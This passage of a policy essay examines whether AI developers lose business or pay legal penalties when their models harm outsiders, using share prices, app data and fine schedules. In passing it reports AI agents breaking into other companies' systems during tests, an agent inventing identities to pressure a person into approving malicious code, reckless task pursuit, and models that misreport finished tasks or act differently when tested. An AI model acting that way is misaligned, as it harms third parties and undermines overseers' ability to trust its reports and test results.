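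Suppose a developer has a billion customers in a world of 8 billion people. Each year there is a one-in-1,000 chance that somebody uses its model to start an epidemic, which would kill one person in 100. Everyone's risk of dying this way is one in 100,000 a year. On average, that is 80,000 deaths a year, 10,000 of them among the developer's customers.

A customer who cancels her subscription still faces a risk of one in 100,000, because the attacker can still use the model and the epidemic could still reach her. Suppose, generously, that the risk shrinks in proportion to the developer's customer base, and that her leaving reduces it by a billionth of its size. If she values her life at $10 million, the whole risk costs her $100 a year, and cancelling saves her a ten-millionth of a dollar. The same reduction is worth about $800 a year across all 8 billion people. That is more than many subscriptions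 cost, but almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Like the parents who were angry about the river, she can free-ride on others, and here the group is far larger. If she moves to a rival whose model is just as dangerous, the total risk doesn't fall at all.

By contrast, a developer can charge more for reducing a risk to the customer's own business. Suppose the developer's coding agent has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of wiping a business customer's database, at a cost of $1 million. The customer's expected loss is $1,000 a year. Halving the risk would save the customer an expected $500 a year, so the developer could charge up to that much more. With 100,000 such customers, that is worth up to $50 million a year.

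Halving the risk of the epidemic would save an average of 40,000 lives a year, worth $400 billion if each life is valued at $10 million. But a customer has no reason to pay extra for this reduction in risk, because she gets the same protection whether or not she buys from the developer.

Investors are in a similar position. A shareholder can avoid a financial loss by selling her shares in time, but that doesn't protect her from the epidemic. A cloud company that supplies most of a developer's computers could reduce the risk on its own by threatening to withdraw, though this would put its own revenue at stake.

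### When a safer model is a better product

Harm to customers and harm to outsiders, treated so far as separate problems, often come from the same flaw, and customers will then pay to have it fixed. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025 and that businesses used them much more as a result.

Deception is a good example. In one experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no more accurate. Researchers also test whether models will falsely mark tasks as complete. A company that pays an agent to check its invoices doesn't want either behaviour. Researchers who worry about loss of control don't either, because people cannot easily oversee a system that misleads them.

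Harm to an outsider can also reveal a danger to customers, as when a tyre bursts and injures a cyclist. Linford (2026) reports in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over 80 loss-of-control incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These incidents fall well short of an irreversible loss of control, but a business about to give such an agent access to its network might reasonably ask whether the agent would stay within its limits there.

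Customers therefore have a selfish reason to pay for much safety work. They want models that state facts correctly, follow instructions, stay within their permissions, report honestly what they have done, protect private data and ignore hidden instructions from attackers. This is a serious objection to the claim that markets give developers no reason to invest in safety.

Even so, customers will pay only for the part of the benefit that they receive. If an AI agent's mistake would cost its owner $1,000 and other people $9,000, the owner will pay at most $1,000 to prevent it. If prevention costs $3,000, the owner won't buy it, even though it would avoid $10,000 of harm.

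Customers also have to notice the flaw. A business that tests an agent on 1,000 tasks will probably not see a failure that happens once in 10 million. Models can sometimes tell a test from real use and behave differently, which could make both customers' trials and developers' own checks misleading. In one study, models that researchers had adjusted to sound warmer were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests. A customer who enjoys the warmth may stay because of the same change that made the advice worse.

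Better reliability doesn't always reduce total harm. If a developer halves the failure rate per task and customers respond by giving the agent three times as many tasks, the number of failures rises by half.

### Turning away a paying customer

A model that follows instructions perfectly does not protect outsiders when a user tells it to harm them. Fraudsters want convincing cloned voices and hackers want working code, so a more reliable model is more useful to both.

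To prevent misuse, a developer has to refuse some requests from paying users, monitor accounts and check who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities. It loses some sales to criminals, and probably loses more by annoying honest customers. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher. The filter hinders her work, while its benefit is spread over everyone an attacker might have infected.

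Some buyers want models that refuse dangerous requests. A bank that uses a model in its customer service chatbot would be embarrassed if the chatbot explained how to build a bomb. But the bank needs those refusals only on its own website, and it gains almost nothing if the model also refuses the same request from a stranger elsewhere.

Li and colleagues similarly conclude that tests of a model's capabilities, which can catch problems such as hallucination, mostly protect users, while protecting everyone else also requires examining how people use the model. They think developers rarely have an incentive to examine this use, so outside bodies will probably have to encourage or enforce it. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival.

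Customer demand supports some research on preventing loss of control of AI systems, but not enough. Businesses will pay for an agent they can stop and correct during ordinary work, and some of the research behind such agents should also help with more powerful systems. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a failure that is very unlikely in any one year and would hurt their competitors just as badly.

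## Have AI developers paid a market price for harm to outsiders?

No AI developer is known to have lost much business because its systems harmed outsiders. The nearest case is a campaign in early 2026 to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's work for the military, and it had only a small effect on the number of users. But a penalty could easily have gone unnoticed, because the companies were growing very fast and some of the most important had no share price.

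### Measuring losses without a share price

An event study needs a daily share price, which most companies behind AI incidents don't have. Allmendinger and colleagues found that 6,771 of their 9,001 incidents involved no company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. They linked OpenAI, which is still privately owned, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

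Outsiders usually learn what a private company is worth only when it raises money. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion in May 2026, and its share offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion in November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). About $79 billion of the increase was cash from the new shares. If both valuations count shares in the same way, the existing business gained about 47 percent in six months. If a scandal that summer had reduced the company's value by 5 percent, or about $75 billion, the gain would have been 55 percent without it, but nobody could tell from two prices half a year apart whether such a loss had occurred.

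Anthropic has had a daily market price since 19 November, but it is not yet much use for measuring a reputational penalty. Armour and colleagues estimated each share's normal returns from 260 trading days, and by 4 December Anthropic had only 11. The price also swings widely. It rose 10.98 percent on 4 December alone, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). A 2 percent penalty would be hard to detect among movements of that size.

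Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have long stock price histories, but they earn most of their money from products other than AI. If an incident cost a $2 trillion company $1 billion in AI sales, the company would lose 0.05 percent of its value.

App data are available daily and cover private companies, but they mostly track consumers, many of whom pay nothing. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) found that 34 percent of surveyed Claude users and 32 percent of surveyed ChatGPT users had a paid plan. App data also miss businesses that buy access to a model directly. Deleting an app is weak evidence of a lost customer, because many people use several chatbots. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 237 users and found that they routinely kept two or three chatbots and chose between them by task.

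### Share prices after AI failures

Most event studies of AI incidents cover companies that use AI, not those that develop it. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that share prices fell. They fell most after accuracy failures, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures. This order fits the theory, but only loosely. Inaccurate answers mostly hurt the people who use a service, while unfair algorithms often hurt people who never chose it, such as job applicants. However, safety failures can hurt either group, and some victims of unfairness are customers.

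*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) gives a much larger estimate, an average abnormal return of −21.04 percent for just five American financial firms. That is close to the one-day loss when a firm first admits to false accounting. In such a small sample, one firm's collapse for unrelated reasons could produce most of that average.

Research on hacking gives another reason for caution. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* examined incidents from 2012 to 2022 and found no significant average loss across the market after correcting for two problems with standard tests. Share prices become more volatile around such news, and firms' abnormal returns on the same days tend to move together, so standard tests exaggerate the amount of independent evidence. AI incidents also come in clusters, as in the summer of 2026.

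The usual benchmark can also mislead when an industry has few firms. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the economic consultancy Brattle, gives the example of the chipmakers Intel and AMD. If bad news about Intel lifts AMD's shares, an index that includes AMD will rise too, and Intel's loss relative to the index will look too large. News that makes investors expect stricter rules for every AI company would make the offender's loss look too small, because the index would also fall.

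Allmendinger and colleagues report that Jiang and others found share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that type of risk. Investors who have read the warning are presumably less surprised. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles to test whether shares that move with news about a given AI risk earn different returns on average. Only misinformation gave consistent results, and the paper links the most intense news on that topic to policy attention and clearer regulation. Investors may therefore have been thinking more about future rules than about the people who were misled.

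The best-known fall in an AI developer's share price followed a mistake that hurt nobody. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion drop in Alphabet's value, according to *RealHarm* (2025). The most likely reason is that investors feared Google's product was worse than its rivals'. One case can't establish a rule, but this one suggests that investors react strongly when they think customers will prefer another product.

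### Models that broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026 several developers admitted that their models had broken into other companies' systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed the first case in late July, followed by Anthropic about a week later and Meta in early August. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, a company it had hired to run the tests. The error let the model reach the internet, where it exploited a security flaw in another company's service. In September *The Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

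The companies whose systems the models entered were outsiders, but the incidents also gave customers information about the product. Even so, no large customer is known to have left a developer over the break-ins.

One possible reason is that customers had no safer developer to switch to. Four of the leading developers reported similar incidents within about two months, so a business that left one would probably have moved to another with the same problem. Switching is similarly little help to customers when every supplier fixes prices.

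Customers may also have thought that they could learn little from the tests about the products they were buying. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted without permission during its own tests. One agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. But the institute had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. Less reassuringly, Anthropic found in its own assessment in September that Claude had discounted evidence that its targets were real and had pursued its tasks recklessly.

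Meta's and Alphabet's share prices don't show clearly how investors reacted. Sources disagree on when Meta made its statement. Ortutay dates it to Thursday 6 August, whereas Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) and CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* date it to Wednesday. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made similar disclosures by then, so some of the reaction may have come in July. If Meta's abnormal return varies by about 1.5 percent on an ordinary day, a single event would also have to move the price by about 3 percent, or tens of billions of dollars in market value, to stand out.

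The clearest cost so far is legal. California is suing OpenAI over such incidents, and nobody yet knows what the company will have to pay.

### Grok's images and Cruise's robotaxis

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexualised images of real people. The victims were mostly women who had not consented, and many had never used Grok. The people who requested the images had no selfish reason to stop using it.

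Fortune (2026) reported in early February that Grok's share of the American chatbot app market was at a record 15.2 percent, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier, according to the data company Apptopia. Most of that growth must have come before the scandal. Grok's popularity did not collapse, but the figure can't show whether it would have grown faster without the images. Some people may have left in disgust while others came for the feature.

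Investors were not obviously deterred either. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in February and raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Investors were also buying a successful launch business, so the share price is weak evidence of what they thought of Grok. Regulators in several countries did open investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

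Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, lost far more after harming an outsider. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and the company left the dragging out of its early accounts to regulators. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses the case as an example of how physical harm and a regulatory shutdown can together end a company's position in the market.

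Cruise might have lost passengers anyway, since a car that mishandles a crash is also dangerous to ride in. But regulators took its cars off the road before anyone could see whether passengers would stay away, so the case is evidence of what the law can do and provides little evidence about reputation.

### The customer that objected to safeguards

A developer can also lose business by trying to protect outsiders. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), that label would end Anthropic's federal contracts and bar companies that work with the government from working with Anthropic.

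Anthropic refused and lost its contract on Friday 27 February. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had agreed with OpenAI on limits similar to those Anthropic had asked for, so the dispute may have been about more than the limits.

Anthropic's loss of the contract was an ordinary market penalty, because a customer found a supplier it preferred. The safeguards would mainly have benefited people under surveillance or in danger from weapons, and would have inconvenienced the Pentagon. The loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the value of the deal that OpenAI took over at up to $200 million, about 0.02 percent of investors' valuation of Anthropic in May.

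The supply-chain label is closer to a legal penalty, since it uses the government's authority to keep other customers away. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a briefing by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

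The majority treats the dispute as one about product quality. A buyer that fears its supplier might switch something off during an operation has a selfish reason to choose another supplier, whoever the safeguard was meant to protect.

### The campaign to cancel ChatGPT

Consumers reacted in the opposite direction. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before. One-star reviews rose by 775 percent. The figures come from the data company Sensor Tower, whose analyst Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, compared the two apps over several days:

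| Change from the day before | ChatGPT | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US downloads, Friday 27 February | +14% | +37% |
| US downloads, Saturday | −13% | +51% |
| US daily users, Saturday | −13% | +5% |
| US daily users, Sunday | −5% | +8% |
| Worldwide daily users, Monday 2 March | +3% | +10% |

The fall in ChatGPT's daily users is less serious than it looks, because many people use it for work or study and not at weekends. The number of American daily users was down only 2 percent from the previous week. Website visits were down 17 percent, but Lee's comparison starts from 23 February, a Monday, so the weekend may explain part of that fall too. Downloads jumped on Friday, but by Sunday they were about 6 percent below Thursday's level.

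Claude gained a lot relative to its size. It was the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States by Saturday and led on all phones by Monday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its daily revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by about 60 percent in two days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's. Even if Claude had doubled its audience entirely with former ChatGPT users, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2 percent of its own.

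Claude had also been climbing for other reasons. It ranked 124th in Apple's American app store on 28 January and had risen about 100 places by 22 February, before the contract collapsed. Similarweb, another data company, estimated that Claude's American downloads were about 20 times their January level but cautioned that the military dispute might not be the only cause, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*. ChatGPT's share of the app market had already fallen from 69.1 to 45.3 percent over the previous year, or about two percentage points a month, according to figures in Fortune.

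Shopifreaks' *ChatGPT uninstalls jump 132% year over year in April* (2026) reports that deletions were 413 percent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 percent higher in April. ChatGPT had many more users than in 2025, so deletions would have risen anyway. If user growth explains all of April's increase, and deletions were about equal in March and April 2025, the campaign roughly doubled deletions in March and had no effect in April. If people were still leaving in protest in April, the effect was larger and lasted longer.

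Figures from the campaign, QuitGPT, are harder to interpret. It claimed that 1.5 million people had taken action, but that included sharing a message or registering on its website. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* cites a later claim of 2.5 million signatures and notes that the campaign began in January, before the Pentagon deal.

Suppose every signature came from a ChatGPT user, a third of the signers had been paying $20 a month, and all of those subscribers stayed away for a year. OpenAI would lose about $200 million in revenue, as much as the Pentagon deal could bring in. The true loss was probably much smaller, because signing a petition is easier than giving up a product and some of those who left will have returned. Apptopia (2026) found that very frequent users of chatbot apps almost never stop using them. Still, by this estimate, a boycott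 by well under 1 percent of ChatGPT's users could in principle cancel out the revenue from a contract of this size.

The boycott did not stop OpenAI from growing. At its developer conference in September, the company reported 1.2 billion weekly users. It had missed a target of a billion by the end of 2025, but that was before the boycott.

The campaign is the best evidence so far that consumers will leave an AI developer out of concern for other people. A user who switched to Claude was no safer from military surveillance than one who stayed. Switching was easy, which makes free riding less of an obstacle. But nobody had yet been harmed, so users were objecting to what might happen. Some may have worried about their own conversations, and others may have been taking sides politically, since President Trump had just called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,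 later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy".

### A safety warning before a share sale

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its shares, several well-known scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised the statement. The signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. This accuses the company of breaking a promise about outsiders as well as endangering them.

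Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the offering raised a record $81.3 billion for the company and a few existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares ended their first day at just over $97, up 17 percent, while American share indexes hit seven-month lows. The investment bank Needham advised clients to buy and set a price target of $150, according to Dina (2026) in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*.

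The 17 percent rise is not an abnormal return in the event-study sense, because there was no price from the day before the statement to compare it with. A first-day rise is also normal, since banks often price new shares below what they expect buyers to pay. Most investors had probably placed their orders before the statement, and other news also affected demand. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive the week before and says that people had originally expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

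The statement may also have given investors little new information. Anthropic had warned in its own prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who had read that and still wanted the shares were unlikely to change their minds because scientists agreed with it. By 3 December the price had dropped to about $82.80, slightly below the offering price, before jumping the next day. Neither the first-day rise nor the later fall is good evidence of how investors responded to the scientists' warning.

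### When the victims are users

If reputation protects customers better than outsiders, developers should respond more strongly when a chatbot harms the person using it. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. About a month later OpenAI introduced parental controls. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, faced similar suits and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with those characters that November.

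Character.AI's change turned away part of its own audience. The company may have feared losing parents' trust, but the lawsuits explain the change equally well. Allmendinger and colleagues describe a similar sequence at other companies and attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement, and Snap added safeguards to its chatbot My AI. xAI also restricted Grok's image feature after regulators intervened, although the people it harmed were outsiders, so these cases don't show that developers do more for users than for other people.

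Users may also struggle to punish this kind of failure, because even a parent can't easily find out how a chatbot responds in a crisis. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested this with 17 chatbots in 150 simulated conversations each. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and kept refusing advice to seek outside help, and the researchers counted the refusals before the chatbot stopped giving that advice. Developers' flagship models appeared at both ends of the range. All four Claude models were among the quickest to stop.

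Repeating the same advice isn't always the best response, so the ranking is not a simple measure of safety. But it covers something that many parents would want to know and couldn't learn from a model's price or general reputation.

### What rapid growth can hide

These cases became prominent partly because people were already angry, which should make a loss of business more likely. The losses were still small or invisible, which is some evidence that developers lose little business when they harm outsiders. However, the cases leave out customers who left quietly. For example, a bank that rejects a model after reading about a break-in has no reason to announce its decision.

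Growth makes such losses hard to see. If a developer's sales are rising by 10 percent a month and a scandal drives away 3 percent of its customers, sales still rise by almost 7 percent. Comparing the developer with its rivals helps, but the rivals may have gained the customers it lost, in which case the comparison overstates the loss. The researchers who studied BP's petrol stations after the oil spill avoided this problem by leaving out neighbouring stations. That is hard to do for AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, and nearly any of them could gain the customers another loses.

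Business contracts would be a better test than app downloads. A researcher with several developers' customer records could see whether businesses cut their spending after an incident, and whether they cut it more when the victims were customers like themselves. Incidents that involve only one developer would be the most informative, because its customers could switch to a safer competitor.

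## What should law and buyers do where reputation does not reach?

AI developers seem to lose little business when they harm outsiders, so most of the deterrent has to come from elsewhere. Courts and regulators can penalize developers directly, or lawmakers can change the rules so that developers who harm outsiders lose customers.

### How large should a penalty be?

A firm that expects to pay for all the harm it causes will prevent the harm whenever prevention is cheaper. Wehrly describes the rule that follows from this: the expected penalty for an offence, legal and reputational together, should equal its total cost to society. Since authorities don't catch every offender, those they do catch have to pay more than the harm they did. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in an article on corporate liability, put the amount at the harm divided by the probability of detection. Subtracting what the firm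 loses in reputation leaves the legal penalty, which includes any compensation:

legal penalty = harm ÷ chance of detection − reputational penalty

Suppose the juice maker saves $6 million by selling sugar water for a year. The fraud does $8 million of harm to its customers and has an even chance of being discovered, so the total penalty should be $16 million. Parents who find out stop paying a premium worth $10 million to the firm, so a court needs to add only $6 million.

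Suppose the firm sells real juice but dumps its waste, with the same saving, harm and chance of discovery. The victims are now fishermen and the parents keep buying, so the court has to impose the whole $16 million.

| | Sugar water | Dumped waste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total penalty needed | $16 million | $16 million |
| Reputational penalty | $10 million | None |
| Legal penalty needed | $6 million | $16 million |
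| Firm's expected loss if the court always charges $6 million | $8 million | $3 million |
| Firm's expected loss if the court always charges $16 million | $13 million | $8 million |

If the court charged $6 million in both cases, dumping would be profitable, because the firm would save $6 million and expect to lose $3 million. Charging $16 million in both cases would deter dumping but penalize harm to customers too heavily. A juice maker worried about accidental contamination might spend $13 million to prevent $8 million of harm, and parents would pay for it.

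The victim's identity matters less to the legal penalty when detection is unlikely. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the total penalty should be $80 million, and the legal penalty would be $70 million if the victims were the firm's customers and $80 million if they were not.

Courts would find it difficult to subtract reputational penalties from legal ones. When customers leave a dishonest firm, it loses money, but other people may gain, for instance by avoiding a bad product. Cooter and Porat argue in *Should Courts Deduct Non-Legal Sanctions from Damages?* that courts should in principle deduct that gain from damages, but in practice should deduct the wrongdoer's loss. Iacobucci points out that this loss depends on the fine. Fluet and Mungan (2020) add that buyers learn less from verdicts when authorities rarely punish offenders, so weak enforcement also reduces the reputational penalty.

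These difficulties mostly disappear when the victims are outsiders. If there is no reputational penalty, a court has nothing to estimate or subtract.

### Do outsiders' cases bring larger fines?

Armour and colleagues conclude from their British study that penalties should be "much greater" for wrongs against outsiders than for wrongs against customers or investors. In a post on the research, Armour wrote that regulators who ignore the difference will punish wrongs against outsiders too lightly and the others far too heavily.

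Fines in the study lean slightly in the recommended direction, averaging 0.19 percent of a firm's market value for wrongs against outsiders and 0.13 percent for other wrongs. Adding compensation reverses the order, to 0.19 and 0.31 percent, and the 0.19 figure is implausibly high for such large firms. The amounts in pounds, which Armour and colleagues list case by case, are more reliable. Firms that had wronged customers or investors paid an average of £10.8 million in fines and compensation, in addition to the market penalty, compared with £1.6 million for firms that had wronged outsiders.

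This doesn't prove that the outsider fines were too low, because the right penalty depends on the harm, and many of those cases had no identifiable victim. The recommendation also assumes that reputational penalties for harming outsiders are close to zero, which 14 cases can't establish. Armour and colleagues see the much larger fines that banks later paid for rigging interest rates and currency markets as a sign that regulators had recognised the problem. But the banks' own clients were among the victims of the currency rigging, so those fines may have had little to do with protecting outsiders.

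American air pollution provides better evidence that legal penalties are too low. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson describes how ASARCO had been breaking clean-air rules at its copper smelter in Arizona since 2005. In 2015 the company agreed to spend an estimated $150 million on complying and to pay a $4.5 million penalty, among other obligations. If all the compliance spending was due in 2005, delaying it for ten years was worth about $58 million to ASARCO at an interest rate of 5 percent.

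The case was not unusual. In *Profiting from Pollution*, Atkinson studied every civil Clean Air Act case against factories, power plants and other fixed sources of pollution, and estimates that 36 percent of the violations were profitable even after fines, including almost all the large ones. Total penalties would have to be four times higher to meet the Environmental Protection Agency's stated goal of taking away what firms gained by breaking the rules. Even that would be too little to deter a firm that expects to escape detection half the time.

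### What can the AI laws charge?

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines than the American state laws. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand access to a model and order the provider to reduce the model's risks.

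California's SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety information, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's similar RAISE Act is not yet in force and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the penalties under both laws.

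OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was reportedly about $13 billion. For a developer of that size, the maximum fines compare as follows:

| Law | In force in early December 2026? | Maximum fine | Share of $13 billion revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Yes | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | 3% ($390 million) |
| SB 53 | Yes | $1 million per violation | 0.008% |
| RAISE Act | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.008%, then 0.02% |

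A company with $13 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum fine, about every 40 minutes. If it had an even chance of getting caught and cared only about the fine, it would skip any required safety step that cost more than $500,000. Even for the smallest company that the main duties cover, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum fine is only 0.2 percent of revenue.

The comparison is a little unfair to the state laws, because their fines are for failing to disclose, report or follow a published safety plan, and victims can still sue for the harm itself. Fines for several violations can also add up, and New York's attorney general will be able to ask a court to order a company to change what it does, according to PYMNTS.

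The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a light national standard, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A bipartisan House draft would override state laws for three years, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A Senate draft would also override them, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Whether the Senate draft would protect outsiders better depends mostly on how willing the government would be to block models.

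### Harm larger than the firm

A fine or damages award cannot take more than a firm has. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026) lists limited liability and bankruptcy among the reasons penalties deter too little. Authorities may also spare a firm because a heavy penalty would hurt innocent employees and others, or because the firm has political protection.

The epidemic in the earlier example would kill 80 million people, a loss of $800 trillion if each life is worth $10 million. With a one-in-1,000 chance each year, the expected harm is $800 billion a year. Even if the courts were certain to hold the developer fully liable, a developer worth $1.5 trillion could lose no more than that, so its expected loss would be $1.5 billion a year. Liability would therefore give it no reason to spend more than $1.5 billion a year on eliminating the risk.

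In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm small enough for the developer to pay for. These damages would cover the risk that the same conduct could have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe could leave it unable to pay.

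Suppose a new AI agent has a one-in-ten chance of causing a break-in that costs $10 million, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. If the developer could pay at most $1 trillion, ordinary liability would make it bear only $10 million of that expected cost. To make the developer bear the other $990 million through damages for the break-in, which has only a one-in-ten chance of happening, a court would have to add $9.9 billion in punitive damages to the $10 million in compensation.

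The size of the punitive damages depends almost entirely on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it were one in a million, the damages should be about $1 billion. American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In this example the ratio is 990 to one. The method also works only if smaller accidents come first, because a developer whose model's first failure is catastrophic would never have paid for the risk.

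Weil also supports compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge a careless developer more, so the developer pays for the risk before any accident. The United States similarly requires each nuclear power operator to buy private insurance, and after a larger accident all operators contribute to a common fund, for a total of about $16 billion.

Compulsory insurance for AI harm amounts to a ban if no insurer will sell the required cover, unless the government provides it. In late 2025 several American insurers, including WR Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies, and the industry now has standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, but they have no comparable record of AI disasters. An insurer can also go bankrupt, so insurance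 raises the limit on what victims can recover but does not remove it. Compulsory insurance is therefore more promising for break-ins and fraud than for epidemics.

### Giving customers a reason to care

The law can also work through customers, who can impose far larger losses than a $1 million fine. If a government provides 2 percent of a developer's $13 billion in annual revenue, it can threaten to withdraw $260 million a year. It could make its purchases depend on safeguards that protect outsiders, such as refusing all users, not only government staff, help with biological weapons.

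The best evidence for this approach is that American importers bought about 11 percent less from suppliers after environmental and social scandals. Those importers could choose their suppliers, but in some markets only a few developers may offer a good enough model. A large buyer may also use its influence to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows, so purchasing conditions protect outsiders only if the buyer wants to protect them.

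Making companies liable for harm caused by the models they use would give even selfish buyers a reason to want safer ones. In the earlier example, an AI agent's owner would not pay $3,000 to prevent a mistake that mostly hurt other people. If the law makes the owner compensate them, the mistake costs the owner the full $10,000, and a developer could charge for preventing it. A hospital or an employer would then have reason to drop a model that harmed patients or job applicants.

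This reasoning is the same as in the price premium theory, but direct evidence from AI is lacking. A small company that uses a model may not be able to pay for the harm or tell a safe model from a dangerous one. Liability for honest businesses also doesn't reach criminals, who cause much of the harm to outsiders. The EU has also delayed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which include duties on companies that use AI in areas such as hiring.

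Certification could help buyers compare models. For example, an independent laboratory might test how easily a user can get a model to help with a cyberattack. But most customers will not pay more for a certificate that mainly protects strangers, so it would have to be a condition of a government contract, an insurance policy or a defence against liability. AI models can sometimes detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software did, so a certificate is worth little unless the laboratory also checks how the model behaves in ordinary use.

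### Turning safety plans into promises

A developer that breaks a public promise about safety deceives its customers and investors, even if the harm falls only on outsiders. Disclosure laws can make developers put such promises in writing. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and lets the state fine them for not following it. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from AEI, an American think tank that usually favours light regulation, supports mandatory transparency partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

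For a listed company such as Anthropic, a false statement about safety could also mislead shareholders. In the foreign bribery cases, the heavy losses seemed to come from misleading investors, not from the bribes. A false safety claim might cost the company far less than faked accounts, which change what investors think the company earns. Shareholders may care less about a skipped test for biological weapons risks unless they expect it to lead to lawsuits or lost sales.

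A specific claim like Volkswagen's seems riskier for a company than a green image like BP's, so developers have a reason to keep their promises vague. If a plan says only that the company will "take appropriate measures", nobody can show that the company broke it. The law therefore has to specify what a plan must contain, such as which tests the company will run and what results would stop a release.

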